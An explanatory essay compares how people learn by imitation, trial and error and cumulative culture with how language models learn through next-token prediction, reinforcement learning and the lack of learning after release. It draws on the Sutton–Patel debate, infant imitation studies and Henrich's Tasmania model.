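# How human learning differs from imitation, reward optimisation and continual learning in machine learning

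## What do imitation, reward optimisation and continual learning mean in machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems by adjusting them to data rather than by writing out rules for their behaviour. Its best-known products are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers train them mainly to predict text, much of it written by people, and to produce answers that earn a high numerical score. Most of these networks stop changing once the developer releases them. People, by contrast, copy one another selectively, pursue goals that nobody set them, and keep learning new skills throughout their lives.

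People disagree about how much these differences matter. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. In Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, he describes language models as systems that try to mimic people and have no goals of their own. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him the opposing case that imitating human text gives a network a sensible starting point for learning from experience. Much of the argument depends on a few technical terms that have narrower meanings here than in everyday use.

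### Next-token prediction as imitation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an openly documented family from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, use a list of 250,624 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token on the list. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and the loss at that position is

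loss = −ln p(actual next token | text so far).

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The loss would have been 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. A network that gave all 250,624 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 12.43. After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

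The scheme is older than neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to Andrey Markov and to Claude Shannon, who used tables of counts to predict text one character at a time. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the ideal probability for a token, the one that minimises the loss, is the share of cases in which it followed the exact preceding text in the corpus. If "The cat sat on the" occurs 100 times and "mat" follows 20 times, the ideal probability for "mat" is 0.2, and even an ideal model has a loss of 1.61 nats on each of those 20 occasions. Most long passages occur only once, so a table of counts is not enough to predict what follows new ones, and the network has to generalise.

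Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, express the same point as an identity. The average loss equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from those of the corpus. Training can lower only the divergence, so the objective is to match what the writers wrote, including their mistakes. If a third of them misstate a date in the same context, the model with the lowest loss misstates it a third of the time.

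In machine learning, imitation learning means adjusting a model so that its outputs match the recorded outputs of a demonstrator in the same situation. The standard method is behaviour cloning. An engineer records pairs of situation and action from an expert, then trains a policy π (a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation) to maximise the sum of ln π(action | situation) over the record. Next-token prediction fits this definition. If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, the sum is the negative of the language-modelling loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states this equivalence, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

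Under this equivalence, the 0.2 can be read in two ways. It is a forecast of what a writer will put next, and it is also the probability that the model will write "mat" when it continues the sentence. In the interview, Patel took the first reading and described training as predicting and then updating on surprise. Sutton took the second. For him, the next token is an action, what the model should say, and predicting it does not forecast how the world will respond.

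A known weakness of this kind of imitation is that the network trains on continuing other people's text but in use continues its own. One odd token can lead it into passages unlike any it trained on, where it makes further errors. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that this limit is fundamental. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* instead attributes the problem to imperfect learning, through the architecture, the data or the optimisation, and argues that the objective itself need not make errors grow with the length of the text.

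### Reward, return and value

Imitation requires somebody else's actions to copy, but in reinforcement learning (RL) nobody supplies the right action. The learner starts in a state, such as a position on a chessboard, and picks an action according to its policy. It then moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that this feedback is evaluative rather than instructive, meaning that it measures how good the action was but doesn't identify the action the learner should have taken. The learner therefore has to try different actions, which means passing up ones it has already found to be good.

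The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value function V(s) is the return that the learner can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The learner rarely knows this value and has to estimate it. For chess, a designer might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, with γ = 1. The value of a position is then the probability of winning from it.

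The trouble with chess is that the reward comes at the end, perhaps forty moves after the one that decided the game. Temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results, deals with the delay by letting the learner's own later estimate stand in for the final result. After every step it computes the reward prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, and r the reward received on the way. Take a player who puts her chance of winning at 0.5. She captures a piece and now puts it at 0.8. The game is still on, so the reward is 0, and δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Sutton used this case (without the numbers) to explain to Patel how a person can work towards a goal ten years off: the rise in expected success reinforces the move at once. It also corrects the old estimate by some fraction of the error. With a step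 size of 0.1, the value of the earlier position goes from 0.5 to 0.53.

If she wins next, the reward is 1 and the finished game has no future value, so the last error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two errors, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to 0.5, which is the gap between her first estimate and the result. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* proves this in general, provided the estimates stay fixed during the game. The method makes the same total correction as waiting for the result would, but does so step by step.

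Reward and value are different, though they are easy to confuse. In the example, the capture earned no reward and raised the value estimate only because captures tend to lead to wins. A designer who rewarded the player for each capture would have changed the goal, and the player might learn to take pieces even when that makes it lose the game.

### How developers make a current language model

*K2-Horizon* gives token counts for the whole training sequence, which most developers do not publish. Its largest model has about 375 billion weights. Pretraining, which used most of the computing, trained the model to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The model then trained with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, in passages that grew to as long as 512,000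 tokens. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning that software pipelines had generated them, so the model learned partly by imitating the output of other machines.

Pretraining leaves a network that, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". Developers address this with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts paired with good responses and train the network on them with the loss already described. Like pretraining, this is imitation, but the demonstrations are fewer and better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) called this step "imitation learning" and got better results by counting the loss only on the response tokens.

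Language models are next trained with rewards, which can come from human preferences or an automatic checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses by the model to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty usually keeps the language model close to a reference copy during this step. The practical advantage, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), is that annotators only have to compare responses, not write them. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026). This checker might compare a mathematical answer with the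 known solution. For tasks that can be checked this way, developers often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why*.

For a language model the action is typically the whole response, and one number scores it. The mathematics then comes out surprisingly close to imitation. In fine-tuning, the weights move so as to raise ln π(y | x), the log-probability of a demonstrated response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, as Huang and colleagues write it, they move along

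r(x, y) · ∇ ln π(y | x), averaged over responses y that the model itself produces,

where ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the quantity fastest. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model in effect imitates its own successes.

A response the model never produces therefore contributes nothing to the update. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning is "a sculptor, not a source". This fairly describes a single update but is a little too strong as a general claim, because the same weights produce every response, and reinforcing one can make a different one more likely.

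The order of the stages varies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the standard recipe as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. *K2-Horizon* trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, then averaged their weights into a single model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. This fine-tuning, which is a form of imitation, took 8.6 of the 13.3 days that followed mid-training, and reinforcement learning took the other 4.7.

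### What happens after release

After training, a model's weights stop changing. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights, and that its apparent memory of a user is stored text that the system looks up when needed. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) goes further, claiming that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

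Whether that is right depends on what counts as learning. A user can put the rules of an invented card game into a prompt, and a good model will play by them. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, according to Transformer. Some models accept a million tokens or more at a time, so the adaptation can be extensive, but it lasts only as long as the material remains in the input. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge methods that adjust a model while it is in use, but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system.

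Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills indefinitely while keeping what was learned before. Developers change a model's weights at every stage of training. Keeping its old skills is harder, because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new material. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago.

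A network with two weights can show how training on a new task erases an old one. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first task is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 do this. The second task is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). Starting from those weights, gradient descent on the second task alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, since w₂ has no effect on the output for that input. The network now outputs 1 on the first task instead of 2. The weights w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks, but training didn't reach them because nothing in the second round measured performance on the first task. Engineers can reduce this forgetting by, for example, mixing old training material in with the new.

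### Objective, update rule and behaviour

A claim that people do or do not learn like these systems may be about the objective, the update rule or the behaviour. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The update rule is the procedure that turns an experience into a change in the learner. Behaviour is what the learner does afterwards.

Even within machine learning, two rules that estimate the same quantity can make different updates at different times. *Temporal-Difference Learning* has an example about a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. Leaving the highway, he expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck on a side road and expects another 10. The drive from the highway ends up taking 23 minutes. Both rules estimate the expected time remaining. One computes the error in the highway estimate after he gets home, and it is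 23 − 15 = 8 minutes. The temporal-difference rule computes an error of 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes while he is still behind the truck.

Behaviour is a still weaker guide to what produced it. A chess program could come to favour an opening because it learned to copy grandmasters' games, or because it played itself millions of times and that opening won. An observer could not tell which from the move alone. Similarly, when a toddler says a word after her mother does, the match itself may have driven her learning, or she may have wanted some effect and found the sounds by trial. Patel and Sutton disagreed sharply on this question.

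A similar objective is only weak evidence of a similar update rule. Temporal-difference errors have become a leading account of what dopamine does in the brain, but Barto doubts that many people find backpropagation, the method by which deep networks compute their weight changes, very biologically plausible.

### Evolution, culture and a lifetime

A comparison between people and machines must also specify the period over which learning takes place. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish an outer loop from an inner one. In the outer loop, evolution selects a nervous system's starting equipment according to how well animals fare over their whole lives. In the inner loop, an individual starts with that equipment and learns from its surroundings. They stress that no animal starts from a randomly wired network. Newborns, for example, already turn towards faces, a tendency that evolved. Between 6 and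 12 months, infants get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language and worse at telling apart foreign ones, a change that can only come from learning within their own lives.

Culture works on a timescale in between. Patel uses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. It takes a long series of steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it does not poison anyone. No single hunter could work out every step by reasoning. People accumulated the knowledge over generations, and each new hunter learns it from the elders.

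Pretraining does not match any one of these. The network begins with random weights, so training has to supply whatever evolution supplies to an infant. The text it trains on is a product of culture. But all the training happens to one network in one run, which looks more like a lifetime. Anyone who compares *K2-Horizon*'s 15.1 trillion tokens with the number of words a child hears is assuming that pretraining corresponds to a childhood. If it also stands in for part of evolution, the two numbers measure different things.

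## Do children learn by imitation?

In September 2025 Patel suggested to Richard Sutton that children learn by imitation at first. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. Patel was thinking of children who, as infants, try to shape their mouths as their mothers do and repeat words before they understand them, and who later copy the hunters in their band. Sutton said that the infants he sees wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy. He added that an infant may want to make the same sound as its mother but has no example of the action that produces it.

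Patel then brought up school, where adults tell children what to do. Sutton took back the word "never" but said that formal schooling is an exception and that nobody should base a theory on it, since squirrels learn about the world without school. He said that animals have basic processes for predicting events and for controlling them by trial and error, but no basic process for imitation. He agreed with Patel that a young seal hunter has to learn from his elders, but thought this was a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals.

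Psychologists use "imitation" more strictly than Patel did. For them, imitation means copying another person's actions, while emulation means reaching the same result by one's own means. Suppose a child watches her father twist the lid off a biscuit jar. She imitates him if she then twists the lid, but emulates him if she has learned only that the jar holds biscuits and tips it over until the lid falls off. Several well-known experiments distinguish the two, and some bear directly on what Sutton and Patel said.

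### Walking and babbling

Walking fits Sutton's case best. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) studied infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. Earlier researchers had measured infants walking in a straight line over an even surface. The 2012 study observed more than 130 infants in a playroom and another 15 at home, according to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. The researchers counted steps and falls in videos of 15 to 60 minutes, according to Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day*.

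The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. New walkers fell about as often as expert crawlers but travelled farther and faster. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* suggests that this is why expert crawlers switch to walking. That is a trial-and-error explanation, in which the infant tries walking and keeps doing it because of the results.

The study did not compare infants who saw people walk with infants who didn't, so it cannot rule out that infants get the idea of walking from adults. But Dupoux and colleagues point out that infants do not start by trying to imitate how other people move around. They first roll and crawl, which hardly anyone around them does, and only later stand and take a few wobbling steps.

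Dupoux and colleagues make much the same point about the voice. Infants' first vocal play does not sound like the language around them, and infants with hearing loss produce it too. But other people's speech must set the target at some point, since children end up speaking the language they hear.

### Do newborns copy faces?

When Patel said that children imitate, Sutton asked him about the first six months of life. For decades, many psychologists would have answered that infants copy faces from birth. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns match facial and hand gestures, such as an adult sticking out her tongue. This was striking because a newborn has never seen its own face. If it can match an adult's expression, evolution must have supplied the link between seeing an expression and making it.

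The usual test compares two gestures. If infants stick out their tongues more often after seeing an adult do so than after seeing an adult open their mouth, the experimenter counts this as imitation. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) presented 106 infants with eleven models for a minute each, at about 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine were gestures: four with the face, two with the hand and three with the voice. The other two were objects that moved somewhat like a face, a spoon poking out of a tube and a box that opened. The researchers could check whether infants made a gesture more often after the matching model than after each of the ten others. They excluded infants who slept or cried, which left 64 for the analysis across all four ages.

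When the open mouth was the only comparison, the old result reappeared. Infants stuck out their tongues significantly more after seeing someone stick out a tongue, both at 1 week and at 9 weeks. When the comparison was a happy face, the difference was not significant at any age. In 14 of the 36 combinations of nine gestures and four ages, infants made the matching gesture significantly more often than after at least one other model, so a researcher who happened to choose that model as the comparison would have reported imitation. The infants never made the matching gesture significantly more often than after each of the ten other models.

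Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed that study's data and claimed to find imitation of tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) dismisses their analysis as post hoc and statistically liberal. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* argues that most studies with negative results tested infants after the first week of life, while the great majority of studies within that week found imitation. This objection applies to Oostenbroek and colleagues, whose infants were on average 11 days old at the first session.

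Even if the defenders of neonatal imitation are right, the evidence supports little more than one gesture. A meta-analysis described in *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques* found that tongue protrusion was the most consistently matched gesture, and perhaps the only one. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes ways to explain it without imitation. A tongue coming towards an infant may look like a nipple and trigger a sucking reflex. Or infants may stick out their tongues at anything interesting, since they also do it in response to bright lights and music.

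Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may first appear at around 6 to 8 months. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concludes from their results that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to. The evidence therefore favours Sutton's view for the first six months.

### The lamp and the forehead

By 14 months, infants will copy an action they would be unlikely to think of themselves. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had infants of that age watch an adult bend forward and switch on a light box with her forehead. Some saw her do it with her hands resting on the table, and others while she held a blanket around herself. When the infants got the box a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their foreheads, and far fewer of the others did.

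Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that infants judge whether the action makes sense. If the adult used her head even though her hands were free, doing so may have some advantage. If her hands were busy, she used her head because she couldn't use her hands, and an infant with free hands doesn't need to do the same. On this view, early imitation is selective and involves inference.

Later experiments put this interpretation in doubt. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports the original pattern in a new sample, with 10 of 14 infants using their heads after seeing free hands and 4 of 14 after seeing busy ones. But when the experimenters first let infants get used to the blanket, 11 of 15 used their heads even though the adult's hands had been busy. Perhaps the blanket had distracted the original infants from the adult's head movement. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months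 Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 10 of 20 children copied the head touch when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible, not a significant difference.

All these groups are small, and it remains unclear why some infants copy and others don't. The evidence that infants copy at all is much stronger. None of the children in the last study's baseline group used their heads. In the blanket experiment, every infant also touched the lamp by hand, so those who used their foreheads had an easier way available. They had picked up a particular action from someone else, which Sutton says does not happen. However, they already had the skill to do it, since 14-month-olds know how to lower their heads.

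### Useless steps on a puzzle box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested whether learners copy less when they can see how a device works. The experiment used two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, where the stick hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. Only the actions at the front were needed to get the reward, but learners could not see this with the opaque box.

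The learners were 12 chimpanzees aged 2 to 6 at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged 3 and 4 at Scottish nurseries. The reward was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. Each learner watched three demonstrations before a first attempt and had three attempts with each box. Half began with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. Horner and Whiten calculated the share of each learner's stick insertions that went into the useless hole. The medians were as follows.

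| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque and they couldn't judge it, but dropped it once they could see the barrier in the transparent box. Those that started with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque. The children copied the useless step with either box, even though, as far as they knew, nobody was watching. The experimenter had left the room because children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying.

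The chimpanzees are as much a problem for Sutton's view as the children are. They included the useless step from their first attempt at the opaque box, before any reward could have taught it to them. They also tended to open the door as the demonstrator had. Those that saw the demonstrator lift it lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that saw it slid aside. Each group had only six animals, and they had grown up in regular contact with people, though Horner and Whiten argue that this contact was too slight to explain the result. These results make it hard to maintain that psychology has found nothing like imitation. Sutton could still say that imitation is not *basic*, if animals assemble it from simpler kinds of learning, and Heyes's view would support him.

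Copying steps in a demonstration that plainly don't contribute to the result has since become known as overimitation. The obvious explanation is that children want to please the adult or join in a game. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to make these motives as unlikely as they could. They first trained 63 children, aged 3 to 5, to spot useless steps. The experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise children who said the feather was unnecessary. Next, he brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, took a toy turtle out of it using both useful and useless steps, put the turtle back, and left the room. He told the children to get the turtle out however they wanted.

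Children who saw the demonstration performed the useless steps far more often than 62 children who had the same training but saw no demonstration. The odds were about 147, 22 and 5 times as high for the three objects tested. Children who had been best at spotting silly steps in training copied the useless steps in the demonstration just as often as the rest.

The experimenter warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. *The hidden structure of overimitation* reports no significant drop in overimitation. Each child was tested with only one of two objects after this warning, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but the children clearly did not stop overimitating.

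Lyons and colleagues believe that when an adult deliberately does something to an unfamiliar object, young children automatically take the action to be necessary. On this view, children copy a useless step because they think it works, so they should leave it out when it could not work. The researchers tested this with an object in two halves. The experimenter performed the useless step on one half and the useful step on the other. Children often copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves. Without the connector, they did not perform it significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

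Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival explanation, in which children take the demonstration to show how everyone ought to do the task and so see leaving out a step as a mistake. This is consistent with the finding that some children thought the game was about copying. It fits the result with the two-part object less well, since a rule about the proper way to do something would apply whether or not the parts touched. Both explanations may be true.

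One useless step in the experiment was to turn a metal basket on one of the objects. Some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle on top. Of those who copied this step, 78% used an easier grip, so they copied what the adult did to the basket but not the adult's exact movements.

### The correspondence problem

A child sees and hears what other people do, but not the commands that move their bodies. To copy them, she must find the commands that will make her own body do something equivalent. Researchers call this the correspondence problem.

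When a mother says "ba" to her infant, her brain sends precisely timed commands to her lips, tongue, larynx and breathing muscles. The infant hears the sound and sees her lips, but has no access to the commands. It also cannot aim for exactly the same sound, because its vocal tract is much shorter than an adult's and produces different frequencies. It must somehow treat its own high "ba" and its mother's lower one as the same, then find the commands that produce its version.

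Infants can learn the commands for speech through practice, as a simplified case shows. Suppose speech needed only one command, u, and the sound had only one quality, s, with s = 2u + 1. The infant doesn't know this rule. While babbling, it tries u = 1 and hears 3, then tries u = 2 and hears 5. Now its mother makes a sound that corresponds to 9 on the infant's scale. The infant can extend the pattern from its own attempts to arrive at u = 4. Its mother's sound provided the target, but the infant used what it had learned from babbling to find the command. Real speech involves dozens of muscles and no such simple rule, so the first guess is usually wrong and the infant has to keep trying.

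Facial expressions are harder to imitate than sounds, because an infant can hear its own voice but cannot see its own face. It might learn how its movements correspond to the expressions it sees from mirrors, or from adults who smile back when it smiles. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* favours this kind of explanation, in which imitation depends on learned links between perception and movement and begins towards the end of the first year. The dispute over newborns is largely about whether they have evolved, inborn links that solve the correspondence problem for a few gestures.

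A language model does not have this problem, because the writer's next token is already in the format that the network must produce and training can raise its probability directly. Behaviour cloning works only because its training data include the demonstrator's actions. An infant sees and hears only the effects of those actions, so it has no action whose probability it could raise.

Patel compared a network's wrong guesses early in training with a child's failed attempts at a word. Both miss a target, but training corrects the network using the output it should have given, while the child hears only that the word came out wrong and has to discover what to do differently with her tongue. In this sense, Sutton is right that infants have no targets for their actions. The difference lies in the form of the examples, so it also applies to some machines. A robot that learns from videos of people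 has no record of their muscle commands either.

### Copying for a reason

By adulthood people have mostly learned the translation, and can immediately repeat an ordinary sentence they hear in their own language. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that they still differ from language models. A model that sees output X in context Y during pretraining will produce X in context Y. If Alice hears Bob say X in that context, she may ask him what he is talking about, and she will start to say X herself only if she has some reason to.

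Put this way, the claim about models needs some qualification. A single occurrence of X raises its probability only a little, and if the training text often has somebody challenge Bob's remark, the model will produce the challenge too. Byrnes's point still holds, because the model is then copying Alice.

Byrnes distinguishes between predicting an action and performing it. Alice can learn that Bob would say X in a given situation and keep that as a fact about Bob, whereas a pretrained model uses the same probabilities to predict a writer's next word and to produce its own. Byrnes agrees that being able to predict Bob helps Alice, but he thinks a mechanism that made her repeat him by reflex would hinder her learning.

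Overimitation fits his account quite well, though it may look like such a reflex. On either explanation above, the child has a reason to copy the useless step, because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is necessary or that it is how one does the task.

The best reply to Byrnes is that people also copy without deciding to. A woman who moves from Glasgow to London may return ten years later with different vowels, and close friends come to share phrases and gestures. Most of these people never chose to change, and some notice only when somebody points it out. This looks very much like hearing X many times in context Y and then saying X in that context.

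Byrnes could answer that people want to fit in, and that this wish affects them whether or not they notice it. That is a plausible account of teenage slang. But if any unnoticed wish counts as a reason, it's hard to say what evidence could count against his claim. It would help to know whether people also drift towards the speech of people they dislike and don't want to resemble. If they do, exposure alone can be enough to change how someone speaks.

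Even so, this reply is limited, because the woman from Glasgow has changed how she pronounces what she wants to say without starting to assert whatever Londoners say around her. Pretraining does not separate pronunciation from assertion in this way, since the same update applies to a writer's spelling, style and opinions. Another reply to Byrnes is that the label hardly matters, because examples from other people speed up learning whether one calls it imitation or prediction. That is fair as a point about how quickly somebody becomes competent, but it doesn't help explain what she will do with a particular example.

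Children imitate in the psychologist's sense, and Sutton was wrong to deny it. But they do not acquire their first skills by imitation in the machine-learning sense. A demonstration mostly gives a young child something to aim for, such as a sound or a sequence of changes to a box, and she has to find the movements by practice. The closest human case to machine imitation learning is the unplanned drift of an accent, which happens in people who can already speak.

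## Does predicting human text amount to cultural learning?

Sutton saw what a young seal hunter learns from his elders as a minor addition to animal learning, but researchers who study cultural evolution think it matters far more. They study cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that improve over generations beyond what one person could work out alone, and credit it with letting people live in places like the Arctic. Language models train on the written part of this culture, so pretraining might be a machine version of how the young hunter learns. To judge whether it is, we first need to know how culture accumulates.

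### Skills that nobody worked out alone

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how hunters in Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows. The job took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and four of the tools had no other use. The hunters had to straighten gnarled wood, carve barbed heads from bone and attach feathers, and a small mistake could make the arrow much worse. An intelligent castaway would probably starve before he worked out how to make them. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) argues more generally that societies have built up adaptations too complex and interdependent for a single generation to develop, so every child has to learn them from other people.

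The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the way culture accumulates to a ratchet. Suppose one hunter finds a better way to fix feathers to a shaft. If others copy it faithfully, the group keeps the improvement after he dies, and the next inventor can start from there. Otherwise, somebody has to rediscover it. Chimpanzees copy each other and occasionally invent things, but Tomasello argues that they don't copy faithfully enough to keep one improvement until the next comes along.

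Copying a poor hunter faithfully is no use, so it also matters whom people copy. Psychologists call the rules people use to choose social learning strategies. A learner may copy whoever brings home the most meat. If success is hard to see, as with a healer whose patients mostly get better anyway, she may copy whoever has prestige, meaning whoever others already defer to. Or she may do what most people do. All three rules take little effort to follow, because she doesn't need to know why a method works.

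Combining the rules also makes up for weaknesses in each. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, describe a young hunter who picks out the three best hunters in his community and then does what most of them do. If only one of the three wears a lucky feather, the young hunter won't wear one, as he would if he copied that hunter alone.

Teaching helps differently, by giving the learner some of the correction that a demonstration leaves out. For example, a father who sees his daughter holding the shaft wrongly can move her hand.

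Skill can accumulate like this without anyone understanding the task better. In an experiment in Lille, 70 students in 14 chains of five tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and the next one in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their results. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first students' final attempts to 145.7 on the fifth students', close to the maximum possible of about 154. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The first students in the chains got an average of 4.6 right, and the last got 4.5.

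Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster than the first group's. Students who inherited a theory about how far the weights should be from the axle became better at answering questions about distance and worse at answering questions about balance. They had mostly built balanced wheels, so they had seen little of how unbalanced ones behave.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone for 25 attempts, so it cannot show that a chain of people does better than one persistent person. It shows that a technique can improve without any improvement in understanding. But every student rolled the wheel down the track, so they could find out that an arrangement was fast without knowing why.

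### How copying the best can raise the average

Henrich's paper models how a skill might improve through copying, even though most people who copy an expert end up worse than the expert.

Suppose there are N arrow-makers, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few, through luck or experiment, end up more skilled. Henrich represents their results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the upper side. Its peak is α below the skill of the person they copied, so α measures how far a typical learner falls short, and β measures how widely the learners' results vary.

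Two standard facts about this distribution supply the rest. The average result is εβ above the peak, where ε is about 0.577. The best of N results is, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the peak. The following generation copies that best result, and its own peak is α lower. From one generation to the next, then, the peak moves up by β(ε + ln N) and down by α, and the average moves with it:

change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N).

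The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from having N attempts and copying only the best. Skill holds steady when the two cancel, which happens when ln N = α/β − ε, or

N* = e^(α/β − ε).

For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves it. Only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person she copied, but that is enough because everyone in the next generation copies her.

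For a harder skill, with α/β = 8, the threshold is about 1,674 learners. In a group of 4,000, both skills improve. If the group shrinks to 800, the easier skill still improves slowly, by 0.26β a generation, but the harder one declines by 0.74β, so the same group can get better at some crafts while losing others.

β helps because learners who go wrong in many different ways will sometimes include one whose error is useful, and the group can improve if others pick out that learner to copy. Copying the best learner gains the group little when everyone makes the same mistake.

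### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich suggests that this isolation reduced the number of people a Tasmanian could learn from, and that the hardest skills then decayed. He put the number of learners at about 800, starting from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact and leaving out the children, the old and, since men and women had different crafts, one sex.

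In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the model and its application to Tasmania. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied its best member. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or only the majority, skill does not depend on population size.

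Vaesen and colleagues' evidence on Tasmania is more damaging. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make, requiring little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

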